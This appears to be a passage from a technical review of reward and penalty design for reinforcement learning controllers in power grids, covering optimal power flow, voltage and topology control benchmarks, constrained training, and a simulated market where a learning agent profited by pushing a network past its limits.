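Training only approximates the best policy for a reward, and the approximation may break limits that the best policy would respect. To measure a reward's effect on trained controllers, researchers have to change only the reward and keep the grid, data and algorithm the same. Published results rarely allow this comparison. *Learning the Optimal Power Flow* (Wolgast and Nieße, 2024) reviewed nine papers on training controllers to solve optimal power flow problems. The papers differed in their training data, observations and episode lengths as well as in their rewards. Five subtracted penalties from the objective, three withheld the objective whenever the controller broke a limit, and one had no reward in the usual sense.

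### Subtracting a penalty or withholding the objective

The first design is a *summation reward*, like the solar plant's. The second is a *replacement reward*, which counts the objective only when the grid meets every limit:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = -J - P, \qquad R_{\text{rep}} = \begin{cases} -J + k & \text{if every limit is met} \\ -P & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $J$ is the cost, $P$ is the penalty and $k$ is a constant. The constant is essential. In the town that could save £400 an hour by overloading a line, obeying the limit costs £5,000 and overloading incurs a £100 penalty. If $k$ were zero, the replacement reward would be −5,000 for obeying and −100 for overloading, a much stronger incentive to break the limit than the summation reward provides.

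Suppose the designer sets $k$ to £12,000, the most an hour could cost. Obeying now earns 7,000 and overloading still earns −100. The £400 saving no longer affects the reward for overloading, so the controller cannot gain by breaking the limit to save money. But the reward falls by about 7,000 as soon as the flow passes 100 MW, while each extra MW of cheap power below the limit adds only 40. As with a very large penalty, a network may learn to avoid this drop and little else.

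A smaller constant reduces the drop in reward at the limit, but obeying the limit may no longer be the best choice. If $k$ is £6,000, obeying earns 1,000 at a demand of 150 MW and is still best. At a demand of 200 MW, the cheapest permitted supply costs £8,000 and scores −2,000, while a 10 MW overload scores −100. The best policy then breaks the limit by as little as possible, because the reward for an overload doesn't include the money saved.

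### Four rewards on two grids

Wolgast and Nieße tested both designs on model grids from SimBench, a public collection that includes a year of load and generation data. In their voltage control task, the controller sets the reactive power of five generators on a 59-bus low-voltage grid to minimise the cost of energy losses and reactive power. In their economic dispatch task, it sets the output of 42 generators on a 372-bus high-voltage grid to minimise the cost of generation. Both tasks limit bus voltages, line loadings and the exchange with the external grid.

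The controller makes one decision per episode. It observes all current loads and prices, sets every generator at once and receives its reward. It faces no uncertainty about neighbours or later hours, so a linear penalty with a large enough weight should in principle rule out every avoidable violation.

The learning algorithm was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains one network to predict the reward of an action and another to choose actions with high predictions. Wolgast and Nieße trained each variant ten times, for 1 million steps in voltage control and 2 million in dispatch, and tested it on 6,720 moments that they had kept out of training. They compared four rewards:

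- a summation reward with a default penalty weight of 500 in voltage control and 10,000 in dispatch
- the same reward with ten times the weight
- a replacement reward with $k$ set to the mean cost of 1,000 random actions in random states
- a replacement reward with $k$ set to the worst of those 1,000 costs

They scored cost as the percentage error against a conventional solver's optimum and excluded invalid solutions, so that a controller could not improve its score by breaking limits. In the town, for example, a controller that wastes £400 on one generator and saves £400 by overloading the line has the same bill as the optimal solution, so it would appear to have made no error. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had noticed in *Deriving AC OPF Solutions via Proximal Policy Optimization*, an early study with a replacement reward, that violations could push costs below the solver's, so they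 entered a cost of $20,000 for every case with a violation.

Leaving out invalid solutions has a drawback too. Controllers that fail on different cases have their costs averaged over different cases. This hardly matters when failures are rare, but if a controller fails on half the cases, its average cost may cover only the easy half.

Wolgast and Nieße show the cost errors as box plots, so the table ranks the four rewards by cost error from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). It also lists the shares of invalid solutions for which they give numbers.

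| Reward | Voltage control: cost error | Voltage control: invalid | Dispatch: cost error | Dispatch: invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation, default weight | 1 | 4 (1.19%) | 1 | 4 |
| Summation, tenfold weight | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 (0.126%) |
| Replacement, mean constant | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 (0.097%) |
| Replacement, worst-case constant | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1, but 26% and 69% in two runs |

On both tasks, the default summation reward gave the cheapest solutions and the most violations, as theory predicts for a low weight. In dispatch, the difference between 0.126% and 0.097% is tiny, about 8.5 against 6.5 of the 6,720 test cases. The replacement reward's main advantage there was a significantly lower cost error, with less variation between runs. In voltage control, the tenfold summation reward beat the same replacement reward on both measures. Wolgast and Nieße attribute the reversal to the tasks, since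 cheap actions tend to be compliant in voltage control but not in dispatch.

The tenfold weight probably removed most of the violations in dispatch. In a separate test with the default reward, 1.24% of solutions were invalid when the controller also observed voltages and line flows, and those extra observations made little difference elsewhere. Even so, 0.126% is not negligible for a grid operator, because SimBench divides its year into quarter-hours and that rate means one invalid quarter-hour about every eight days. The rate also counts a voltage just outside its band the same as a severe overload.

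In the two failed runs, the controllers broke limits in 26% and 69% of cases. These were error violations. With the worst-case constant, any violation scores below any valid solution (unless the valid solution costs more than the worst of the 1,000 samples), so the controllers gained nothing by breaking limits. They had learned badly, and Wolgast and Nieße suspect that the large constant destabilised their training.

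The violations that remained under the tenfold summation reward are harder to classify. A larger weight removes trade-offs, but it also increases the penalty for overshooting a limit, which can teach the controller to keep a margin and so reduce errors. Wolgast and Nieße do not report shadow prices, which would help distinguish trade-offs from errors.

The reward was also just one of several influences. When Wolgast and Nieße kept the default reward in voltage control but trained on uniformly random loads and generation, the controllers found almost no valid solutions on realistic test data. A conventional solver failed on more than 99% of those random training states. The two grids are also small. The larger task has 42 settings, while large OPF problems can have thousands.

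### Letting a search choose the reward

A year later, Wolgast (2025), again working with Nieße, treated summation and replacement as two ends of a continuous range in *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* and let a search algorithm choose a point between them. The reward is a weighted sum of a cost term and a penalty term, both rescaled to a common size, and has five adjustable parameters. The table shows their ranges and the values the search found for two of its five tasks.

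| Parameter | Effect | Range | Dispatch | Voltage control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight | Share of the reward that comes from the penalty term | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Invalid objective share | Fraction of the cost term that still counts after a violation (1 for summation, 0 for replacement) | 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Valid reward | Bonus for meeting every limit | 0 to 2 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
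| Invalid penalty | Fixed charge for any violation | 0 to 2 | 1.11 | 0.57 |
| Difference objective | Subtracts the cost before the controller acted | Yes or no | Yes | Yes |

Neither result is a pure summation or replacement reward. The dispatch design is closest to a summation reward with a fixed penalty added at the limit. This is surprising because the 2024 trial favoured replacement for dispatch.

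Each of these values is an average over the five designs with the best combined score. Five values picked at random from the same ranges would average about 1 for the bonus and the charge, and about 0.5 for the first two parameters. Most of the chosen values are close to those averages, which may mean only that those parameters hardly matter. The two clear exceptions are the 0.80 in dispatch and the penalty weight of 0.16 in voltage control.

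The search tried 100 designs on each of the five tasks and trained each design three times for 40,000 steps. It varied the training data, the observations and the scaling of actions along with the reward, so the improvement over the manual design cannot be attributed to the reward alone. In statistical tests across all the tasks, only two to five of the 15 design choices made a significant difference, depending on the measure. A high penalty weight improved compliance and raised costs. Subtracting the starting cost helped on almost every measure, probably because it removes the part of the cost that no action can change and leaves a clearer signal.

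One comparison in this study did change only the reward. As a baseline, Wolgast trained the manual design from 2024 with five penalty weights between 0.1 and 0.9. In a load-shedding task, where the controller pays customers to reduce demand, all five weights gave similarly poor compliance. Designs from the search did far better, and the best found valid solutions in 7% more cases than the conventional solver. Wolgast attributes this to training data with more random states than the manual design had.

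Wolgast also tested whether designs tuned for DDPG would work with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that encourages some randomness in its actions. In dispatch, SAC with the tuned design achieved almost perfect compliance but had the highest cost error of the four combinations of algorithm and design. In voltage control, several SAC runs produced unusually many invalid solutions. The best reward thus depends partly on the algorithm, so the 2024 ranking, obtained with DDPG alone, may not fully apply to other methods.

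### When the grid itself penalises an overload

In topology control, the controller reroutes power by changing how lines connect inside substations. van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed research on this and found that nearly every project had written its own reward. The deduction for losing the grid, for example, ranged from 0.5 to 300 points. They then trained controllers on a 14-bus grid with six of these rewards, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They trained every variant five times without disturbances and five times with an opponent that attacks lines. The table gives averages from tests without attacks.

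| Reward during normal operation | Time steps survived | Time steps overloaded | Survived, after training with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity on all lines | 87.3% | 0.008% | 57.9% |
| The same, plus 500 for finishing and minus 300 for failing | 89.1% | 0.010% | 44.9% |
| Constant reward for surviving | 87.8% | 0.009% | 68.7% |
| Load on the fullest line | 86.1% | 0.016% | 46.1% |
| Low energy losses | 84.5% | 0.012% | 57.2% |
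| Few overloads and disconnected lines | 86.5% | 0.015% | 74.2% |

Van der Sar and colleagues conclude that the choice of reward had minimal impact, which is a fair description of the controllers trained without attacks. Two of the six rewards do not include line limits during normal operation, yet controllers trained on them overloaded lines only 0.009% and 0.012% of the time. A controller that did nothing survived 20.9% of the time steps and had overloads in 0.185% of them.

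A reward that ignores limits can still discourage overloads because of the simulator's rules. An overloaded line disconnects automatically after a few steps, and the episode ends if any consumer or generator loses its connection. An overload therefore puts all of the controller's future reward at risk, whatever the reward formula. In most simulators, a voltage of 1.06 p.u. has no such consequence. The controllers in the experiment also had few chances to behave differently from one another, because they acted only when a line's load exceeded 95% of its limit.

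The last column fits the conclusion less well, since survival ranges from 44.9% to 74.2%. Some of that range may be due to chance, because each figure averages only five runs and PPO learned poorly against the opponent. No controller completed an episode when the tests included attacks.

### The shape of a voltage penalty

Research on voltage control has concentrated on how a penalty should grow as the voltage moves away from nominal. The usual reference point is a benchmark by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, in which each solar inverter is a separate learner and all of them share one reward:

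$$r = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i \in V} l_v(v_i) - \alpha\, l_q$$

The first term averages a voltage penalty $l_v$, which the paper calls a barrier function, over all buses. The second term is the inverters' average reactive power, an easily computed proxy for energy losses, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The permitted voltage range is 0.95 to 1.05 p.u.

Wang and colleagues considered three shapes. The L1 shape grows in proportion to the distance from nominal voltage, and the L2 shape grows with its square. Their own proposal, the bowl, is gently curved inside the band and steep outside it. A later thesis on the same work, *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), sets out the reasoning. Inside the band, the L1 penalty outweighs the cost of reactive power, so inverters spend reactive power on voltages that already comply. The L2 shape reduces that waste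 but may be slow to guide a policy back from outside the band. The bowl is meant to avoid both problems. (It also has a statistical reading, in which voltages follow a bell curve inside the band and a sharper-peaked Laplace distribution outside it.)

The L1 and L2 penalties work like the solar plant's linear and quadratic penalties, except that they start at nominal voltage instead of at the limit. A large enough L1 weight therefore holds the bus at 1.00 p.u., which leaves a margin of 0.05 p.u. for mistakes. The L2 penalty has no abrupt change at the 1.05 p.u. limit, and in the unweighted forms its slope there is only a tenth of the L1 slope.

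Wang and colleagues ran seven learning algorithms on networks with 6 to 38 inverters and reported that the shape of the voltage penalty mattered. *Temporal Prototype-Aware Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (2024) tested all three shapes again with a newer method on the 141-bus and 322-bus networks, and L1, rather than the bowl, performed best in most experiments. Perhaps trained controllers make enough errors to justify the reactive power that L1 wastes in keeping voltages further from their limits.

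Another study, *Reducing Data-Center Load Transfers with Ride-Through-Aware Voltage Control* (November 2026), tests the shape of a control objective by removing one property at a time. It deals with data centres that disconnect from the grid when the voltage stays outside a set envelope for too long. The full objective has four properties: its penalties match the envelope, do not fade while a violation lasts, keep correcting the voltage near nominal, and get steeper towards the envelope's edge. Under one simulated disturbance, the full objective kept both data centres connected, but removing any one property caused a data centre to disconnect.

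Two of those removals involve the penalty shapes described earlier. Replacing the steepening penalty with a constant slope, as in L1, lost a data centre. Setting the penalty to zero near nominal voltage did too, and also caused strong voltage oscillations. A penalty that starts only at the limit gives a controller no guidance until the voltage is out of bounds. However, these results come from a single disturbance, which is weak evidence for ranking shapes, and the best shape for riding through a sudden dip may differ from the best one for ordinary days.

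### Whether penalties are the right tool

Wolgast and Nieße found in their 2024 trial that none of the four rewards gave both the lowest cost and the fewest violations. They write that it "remains unclear whether penalties are even the right approach" to learning constraints, and suggest safe reinforcement learning, which includes the constrained methods described earlier, as a promising alternative.

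Later experiments with penalty weights partly support the objection. *Scalable Self-Supervised Learning for Multiphase AC-OPF in Distribution Systems with Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) trains a neural network to solve optimal power flow (OPF) by directly reducing cost plus penalties, without reinforcement learning. Violations fell as the penalty weight rose, but the cost gap to the optimum was smallest at a weight of 0.00001 and typically largest at a million. The trade-off between cost and compliance appears even without the trial and error of reinforcement learning.

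A heavier penalty does not always improve compliance. In *OpenG2G* (2026), a simulation platform for coordinating AI data centres with the grid, a PPO controller with a larger voltage weight reduced its voltage cost faster during training. But raising the weight to 10,000 made the controller perform worse on cases held out from training, which the paper attributes to poorer generalisation.

The platform also includes a conventional optimising controller that uses multipliers to set the importance of each voltage limit, so its user mainly adjusts the weight on computing throughput. Raising that weight increased throughput but let the voltage swing further towards its lower limit. Replacing the fixed penalty with multipliers therefore did not remove the trade-off, but it let the user control it through a quantity that is easier to understand.

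The evidence that multipliers outperform fixed penalties in reinforcement learning is mixed. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* reports that adding a multiplier to SAC on a 13-bus feeder lowered the share of voltage readings outside the band only from 0.49% to 0.41%. Pan and colleagues found more episodes with many voltage violations under a Lagrangian version of PPO than under PPO itself.

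## Benchmarks that compare cost with compliance

The experiments on reward design show how controllers respond to different penalties, but few show how much money a violation saves. A benchmark can show this if it records operating cost and violations separately, as Pan and colleagues do for a transmission network in *PowerZooJax*. A controller trained only to cut costs ran their grid for less than half the cost of one trained to respect the grid's limits, but it overloaded lines six times as often.

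### A transmission network run for cost alone

The network has 118 buses, 186 lines and 54 generators. Its demand follows data from Great Britain, with wind and solar output subtracted. A simulated day has 48 half-hour steps. At each step the policy receives 410 numbers, including every generator's status, the flow on every line and a perfect forecast of total demand for the next two hours. It outputs two numbers per generator, 108 in total. One switches the generator on or off, and the other raises or lowers its output.

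The simulator overrides any command that would switch a generator too soon after its last change. It then sets the outputs by solving an optimal power flow that includes the line ratings. An overload should therefore occur only when the running generators cannot reach outputs in time that meet demand within those ratings, or when the solver, which stops after 200 iterations, fails to find such outputs. The policy affects overloads mainly through its choice of which generators to run.

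The reward is the negative of the operating cost, which covers fuel, start-ups and the fixed cost of keeping generators running. The simulator separately records how many megawatts the lines carry above their ratings and how far the running generators' spare capacity falls below a 5% reserve margin.

Pan and colleagues trained PPO on the reward alone. They also trained PPO-Lagrangian, which has a multiplier for each of the two kinds of violation and sets the limit for both kinds at zero. They trained each algorithm five times, with each run lasting 20 million steps, or more than 400,000 simulated days. The training data came from April to December 2025 and the test data from January to March 2026.

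Two fixed rules are used as references. Merit order switches on the cheapest generators until their capacity covers demand plus the 5% reserve, regardless of line limits. The all-on rule keeps every generator running. The table gives the average daily cost and the share of half-hours with a violation. Its last two columns show results from tests with lower line ratings and with higher demand.

| Controller | Cost per day | Reserve shortfalls | Overloads | Overloads, ratings cut to 85% | Overloads, demand 15% higher |
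|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | £1.58 million | 7.3% | 35.5% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| Merit order | £2.89 million | 1.0% | 12.4% | 33.7% | 16.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | £3.50 million | 0% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| All on | £4.34 million | 0% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

On an average day, PPO overloaded at least one line in 17 of the 48 half-hours and ran short of reserves in three or four. Both kinds of violation became more common as its operating cost fell during training. Errors usually become rarer as a policy improves, so this suggests that some of PPO's savings depended on breaking limits.

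However, PPO's reward contained no information about the limits. In the town example, this would be like deducting £0 for overloading the line. The result shows what can happen when a designer leaves the limits out of the reward, but it is little evidence of how well a penalty would have worked. To learn that, Pan and colleagues would have had to train PPO on the same task with several fixed penalty weights.

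Merit order also ignores line ratings, but it overloaded lines only about a third as often as PPO. A method that ignores the ratings will overload some lines by accident. A learning algorithm can also find combinations of generators that are cheap because they overload lines, and it will keep using them.

Violations may not explain all of PPO's savings. PPO cost 45% less than merit order while meeting the reserve margin in 93% of half-hours, so it usually had enough capacity running. Merit order may be an expensive way to choose generators, for example if it gives too little weight to start-up and fixed costs.

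### What the constraint achieved and what it cost

PPO-Lagrangian reduced the size of overloads much more than their frequency. Summed over all lines and half-hours, overloads on an average test day came to about 248 MW for PPO and 1.8 MW for PPO-Lagrangian, or roughly 15 MW and 0.6 MW per overloaded half-hour. PPO's total varied widely, and on some days it was more than ten times the average. Some of PPO-Lagrangian's 0.6 MW may come from the solver, which approaches the line ratings gradually and can stop slightly above them.

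The reserve margin was easier to satisfy because it depends on total running capacity, so switching on any generator helps. Switching on the wrong generator can make an overload worse, because overloads depend on where the generators are.

PPO-Lagrangian cost £1.92 million a day more than PPO, but this difference does not isolate the cost of compliance because the two algorithms had different settings. PPO-Lagrangian's learning rate was a sixth of PPO's, and its bonus for random exploration was half as large, so it may have learned a more expensive schedule than the limits required. A conventional solver could provide a better reference by finding the cheapest schedule that meets every limit, but Pan and colleagues do not include one for this task.

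The ceiling of zero may be another reason why PPO-Lagrangian cost more than merit order. The recorded violations cannot be negative, so each multiplier rises whenever there is a violation and never falls. If some overloads are unavoidable, the multiplier for overloads keeps rising until training ends. Its final value then depends on the length of training and the step size, and may far exceed any shadow price. A policy trained with a multiplier that large will raise costs a great deal to make a small overload slightly smaller.

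When the ceiling is zero, limiting the expected total violation is as strict as requiring compliance at every step, because violations can't be negative and their expected total is zero only if every violation is zero. Since PPO-Lagrangian committed violations, it missed the ceiling it was trained under.

### Which overloads were avoidable

Even with every generator running, lines overloaded in 3.5% of half-hours, so some overloads may have been unavoidable. If so, it is fairer to measure how much more often a controller overloads lines than the best available schedule would. If the all-on rule stands in for that schedule, the excess is 32 percentage points for PPO, 9 for merit order and about 2.5 for PPO-Lagrangian.

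The all-on rule is a rough benchmark because running generators have minimum outputs, so keeping one on can overload a line that would otherwise have stayed within its limit. If a better schedule exists, each controller's true excess is larger.

Finding the best schedule would require a search over the whole day. A generator that has just switched off must stay off for a minimum time, so an overload that no action could prevent at 18:00 may result from switching the generator off at 15:00. A test that considered only the actions available at 18:00 would wrongly classify such an overload as unavoidable.

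In one of the two stress tests, demand was 15% higher and PPO-Lagrangian's overload rate rose by 3 points, from 5.9% to 8.9%. The all-on rate rose by 4 points, so PPO-Lagrangian's excess over it fell to about 1.4 points. The harder conditions probably caused most of the extra overloads.

When Pan and colleagues cut the line ratings to 85% of their original values, PPO-Lagrangian's overload rate rose to 15.6%, while the all-on rate rose only to 5.0%. The excess grew to nearly 11 percentage points, so a schedule without overloads existed in many of the half-hours in which PPO-Lagrangian overloaded a line. Its daily cost was still £3.50 million. It had trained only under the original ratings and apparently kept running much the same generators, so lines previously loaded to 85–100% of their old rating were now over the limit.

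Line ratings change in practice, for example when hot weather lowers them. A controller that has learned to stay just inside one set of ratings has no margin when they fall.

### Constraints on switching

In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini and colleagues tested constrained training on a different kind of task, in which the controller rewires substations to keep a grid running for a simulated month. As in van der Sar and colleagues' experiments, an overload threatens the grid's survival, so even the ordinary reward discourages overloads.

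Marchesini and colleagues defined two constraints:

- *Load shedding and islanding*: a step costs 1 if generation falls short of demand, and another 1 if part of the grid becomes disconnected from the rest. The ceiling is zero.
- *Line overload*: each step costs 1 for every line that is overloaded or that the simulator has disconnected because of an overload. The total for the episode has a fixed ceiling.

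Marchesini and colleagues tried both on a 14-bus grid with 50 permitted switching actions. Ordinary PPO kept this grid running for 74% of the month. Lagrangian PPO failed to control it effectively under either constraint and still often exceeded the ceilings. Its overloads were more severe than those of the unconstrained controllers. The researchers suspect the constraints made the task too hard to optimise.

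*MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), a successor benchmark, found a similar pattern. It divided a 14-bus grid among three cooperating controllers and compared them with a single controller that observes and controls the whole grid. The table shows the average share of the episode that the grid survived, over two years of test data.

| Controller | No constraint | Load shedding and islanding | Line overload |
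|---|---|---|---|
| Three controllers, multi-agent PPO | 79% | 19% | 4% |
| Single controller, PPO | 38% | 4% | 1% |
| No action at all | 18% | – | – |

An episode lasts 28 days. Under the overload constraint, the three controllers kept the grid running for little more than a day and the single controller for about seven hours. Without any control, the grid ran for five days.

Marchesini and colleagues nevertheless describe the constraint satisfaction in these runs as promising. For the overload constraint, that may partly reflect how briefly the grid survived, because a collapsed grid adds no more overloads to the total. If the ceiling is 50, a controller that overloads a line at every second step but loses the grid after 80 steps complies with a total of 40, while one that runs the grid for all 8,064 steps and overloads a line in 1% of them exceeds the ceiling with a total of about 81.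 Overloads per step survived would be a fairer measure.

The constraint on load shedding and islanding avoids this problem, since the events it penalises also end the episode. But it produces a cost at most once per episode, which gives the algorithm little to learn from. Discounting weakens this signal further, because with the benchmark's discount factor of 0.99 and five-minute steps, a collapse one day ahead counts for less than 6% of its nominal cost. Policies trained under the constraints tended to settle on a single switching action that increased the lines' spare capacity. With the load shedding and islanding constraint, the grid survived for about a fifth of the episode under such policies.

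The constrained controllers seem to have failed because they learned badly, and probably not because staying within the limits meant giving up much reward. The most successful unconstrained controllers also kept the most spare capacity on their lines, so a constrained controller could have earned more reward and reduced overloads by behaving in much the same way. These results are a reason for caution about Lagrangian versions of PPO on small switching problems, but they may not apply to other constrained methods.

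### Separate multipliers for community batteries

Constrained training has done better on feeders with batteries. In *Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination*, Huang, Yang and Wang (2026) train a controller for four 1,000 kWh batteries and many solar inverters on a 33-bus feeder. Solar panels on 80% of the buses push voltages up at midday, and electric cars charging overnight pull them down. The controller acts every five minutes to minimise the cost of energy and battery wear.

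The method tracks three violation costs separately: how far voltages fall outside the band of 0.95 to 1.05 p.u., how many buses are outside it, and how far lines exceed their ratings. Each cost has its own multiplier and its own neural network to predict future violations. A persistent voltage problem therefore raises the weight on voltage but not the weight on overloads, whereas a single combined cost would raise both.

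The method also changes what the policy observes, using a neural network that follows the layout of the feeder to condense the last hour of grid data into a short summary. Before training the policy, Huang and colleagues train this network to reproduce voltages and line flows consistent with the power flow equations.

Huang and colleagues report that their method reduces the voltage violation degree, the average distance outside the band, by up to 80.5% relative to PPO with fixed penalties in its reward. Their results imply larger reductions, of about 84% and 85%, relative to SAC and TD3 with fixed penalties. The table shows four of the eight methods they tested.

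| Method | Cost per day (Australian dollars) | Voltage violation degree (thousandths of a p.u.) | Bus readings outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with fixed penalties | 1,425 | 1.28 | 0.87% |
| PPO with separate multipliers | 1,453 | 0.77 | 0.79% |
| Grid summary with another constrained algorithm | 1,420 | 0.70 | 0.63% |
| Grid summary and separate multipliers | 1,382 | 0.25 | 0.37% |

The multipliers, with their separate prediction networks, account for about half of the improvement over PPO. They lowered the violation degree from 1.28 to 0.77 and raised the cost by 2%, as one would expect if some of PPO's violations were trade-offs for lower cost. Adding the grid summary lowered the degree further, to 0.25, and also lowered the cost, so the violations it removed were probably errors that better information about the grid helped the policy avoid.

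The summary alone was not enough, since the other constrained algorithm also had it and still left a violation degree of 0.70. Huang and colleagues did not combine the summary with fixed penalties, so it is unclear how much the multipliers add once the policy has the summary. PPO's result also depends on its penalty weights, and a heavier voltage penalty might have narrowed the gap.

The batteries' charging patterns suggest why PPO broke voltage limits. It charged them quickly during the solar peak, so they filled early. A full battery can't absorb more solar power, which leaves the controller fewer ways to hold the voltage down for the rest of the afternoon. The full method charged the batteries more gradually and discharged them more in the evening. It also discarded less solar energy than PPO, 1.7% compared with 2.8%, so it did not reduce violations simply by switching panels off.

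The remaining violations, 0.37% of bus readings, amount to about 35 a day on a 33-bus feeder with 288 steps a day. Dividing the violation degree by that share gives an average excess of 0.07 p.u. per violation, which would mean voltages near 1.12 or 0.88 p.u. For PPO, the same calculation gives 0.15 p.u. These values are surprisingly high, and the two measures may not be on the same scale. If they are, the method has made severe violations rarer and smaller but has not eliminated them.

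On a larger feeder with 69 buses and nine batteries, Huang and colleagues' method had a violation degree about two thirds lower than PPO's. Its average cost was 3% higher, although this difference is smaller than the variation in either method's results. They say the method limits expected totals and does not guarantee that any particular action will keep the grid within its limits.

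## A simulated market in which violations earned money

PPO would have saved just as much money on the 118-bus network without any line ratings. In a loophole violation, by contrast, the controller earns money only because a limit exists and someone pays to uphold it. The clearest example so far is a market simulated by Wolgast, Veith and Nieße (2021), in which a learning agent more than quadrupled its profit by pushing a network towards its limits and often past them.

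### Selling reactive power to a captive buyer

Operators use reactive power to adjust voltages. It has to come from near where it is needed, so an operator cannot just accept the cheapest offers. Some researchers want operators to buy it in local markets, but *Reactive Power Markets*, a review of such designs by Wolgast, Ferenz and Nieße, calls this kind of procurement a difficult and unsolved problem.

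In the 2021 simulation, the operator of a rural 97-bus network owns no voltage equipment and buys all its reactive power from generators. Every 15 minutes, an optimal power flow calculation picks the cheapest set of offers that keeps voltages within 5% of nominal and lines and transformers below 60% of their ratings. The offers are fixed, and the price rises steeply with the amount supplied. A generator that supplies 0.1 Mvar of reactive power makes a profit of €2.50 an hour, while one that supplies 0.4 Mvar makes €40.

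The agent controlled nine loads at eight neighbouring buses. It could shift their consumption in time by roughly an hour and a half without changing the average. Its reward was the profit of nine generators at the same buses, minus a penalty for commands that the loads could not carry out. The agent could not control the generators or change their offers. The reward did not include voltages or line loadings.

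The researchers trained 15 agents with TD3, a refinement of the DDPG algorithm, and tested them on twelve weeks of data held out from training. They compared the results with a baseline in which the nine loads followed their normal demand. Average profit rose by 323%, and all 15 agents beat the baseline by a wide margin. The baseline had three line overloads in the twelve weeks. The agents caused an average of about 2,216 overloads and 3,103 undervoltages. (The test covered 8,028 quarter-hours, and one bad quarter-hour can add several violations to the total because the count treats each bus and line separately.)

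Agents trained with a second algorithm, ACKTR, did not differ significantly from the baseline, so a forecast based on ACKTR alone would have missed the problem.

### Why strict limits paid

The operator's calculation treated every limit as absolute. When a voltage was about to leave its band, the operator bought as much reactive power as was needed to keep it inside, whatever the price. Heavily loaded lines kept distant suppliers from helping, so only the agent's own generators could. By causing the problem, the agent created demand for its reactive power and gained the market power to profit from it.

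Most of the money probably came from violations that the operator paid to prevent. In the three days that the researchers plotted for the most profitable agent, the operator's purchases often held the lowest voltage in the agent's area at exactly 0.95 p.u. The recorded violations occurred when the calculation found no solution and the operator had to relax its limits step by step. Some of the worst earned the agent relatively little. The recorded violations look like a by-product that the reward did not discourage.

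Raising the penalty weight above the shadow price made compliance the best choice for the solar plant, but the reactive power market has a different problem. The operator there already places unlimited weight on its limits, which is why a threatened violation is so valuable to the agent. A fine on the agent could work if it exceeded the payment, but the agent's owner has no reason to add one, since the reward already measures what the owner wants. The operator or a regulator would have to impose the fine, and would first have to show that someone had shifted the loads to cause trouble. Wolgast, Veith and Nieße concede that this is hard, because such an attack is also rational market behaviour.

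### Conditions that favoured the agent

The researchers tripled every load in the network because the agent's loads would otherwise have been too small to cause violations. They call this change quite unrealistic. The baseline had the same enlarged loads and only three overloads, so the tripling alone did little harm. But because of it, the result is little evidence of how vulnerable the original network would be.

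The 60% limit also inflates the overload count. A line at 65% of its rating counts as overloaded, although it is in no danger of overheating. The undervoltage count is easier to accept as reported, because 0.95 p.u. is a common limit in other studies.

The market was simple too. Real operators often have their own equipment for controlling voltage and would probably not run an auction every 15 minutes. In the simulation, the other participants never reacted to the agent. Wolgast, Veith and Nieße chose a setting they expected to be vulnerable, as a proof of concept, so the experiment shows that a learning agent can find such a loophole but not how common loopholes are.

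Other restrictions worked against the agent. It saw only local measurements, owned about 12% of the network's load capacity and 4% of its generating capacity, and could not raise its prices. An agent that could also choose its bids might have earned more.

### The same game played by traders

Electricity traders found such loopholes long before learning agents did. In *increase-decrease (inc-dec) gaming*, a company schedules power that the network cannot carry and profits when the operator pays to undo the schedule. Holmberg (2024), in *The Inc-Dec Game and How to Mitigate It*, explains that this arises because European day-ahead markets set one price for a whole zone and ignore congestion inside it. Closer to delivery, the operator corrects the schedule through *redispatch*, paying for more generation on one side of a congested line and less on the other.

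Suppose the distant plant, which has a 100 MW line to the town that needs 150 MW, can produce only 120 MW. The day-ahead market ignores the line's limit and schedules 120 MW from the distant plant and 30 MW from the local one, whose cost sets the price at £60 per MWh. The operator then has to move 20 MW of generation from the distant plant to the local one. It buys the local power at £60 per MWh and sells the same amount back to the distant plant at £20, the fuel cost that plant saves by generating less. The correction costs £800 an hour.

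Now a second distant generator, which costs £70 per MWh to run, offers 10 MW at a price below its cost so that the market accepts the offer. The market pays it £60 per MWh. The line's schedule rises to 130 MW, and the operator sells the extra 10 MW back to the generator at £20 per MWh. The generator makes £400 an hour without producing anything, and the operator's bill rises to £1,200.

The second generator doesn't need market power to do this, because it takes both prices as given. Holmberg adds that producers with local market power can earn more by pushing the buy-back price down. In the example, the overload exists only in the schedule, and the operator removes it before any power flows, whereas the agent in the reactive power market changed the actual flows. Still, large last-minute corrections leave an operator with fewer options and could raise the risk of blackouts.

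Inc-dec gaming has also occurred in real markets. Enron made it notorious during California's energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, and US markets later adopted local prices, largely to reduce it. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, estimated in 2011 that inc-dec gaming around the congested boundary between Scotland and England had raised redispatch costs by £19 million to £36 million, and that the use of market power there had added a further £106 million to £115 million. Holmberg also cites a Bloomberg estimate that British wind farms that overstate their expected output cost consumers about £100 million a year. In 2023 Ofgem fined the owner of a large gas plant £24 million for allegedly acting strategically when the operator needed the plant to cut its output.

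These sums depend on what the companies would have done without the incentive, which nobody can observe. The simulation has less of this problem because the researchers could run the same twelve weeks with ordinary loads.

Most of this evidence comes from high-voltage transmission. Holmberg reports an argument that gaming should be rarer in local networks, where volumes are smaller and the operators' behaviour is harder to predict. But consumers can also game the market, by scheduling extra demand behind a congested line and then accepting payment to drop it. *Stochastic Mean Field Game for Strategic Bidding of Consumers* (2024) models this strategy in local networks and warns that it can worsen congestion and bring the consumers windfall profits.

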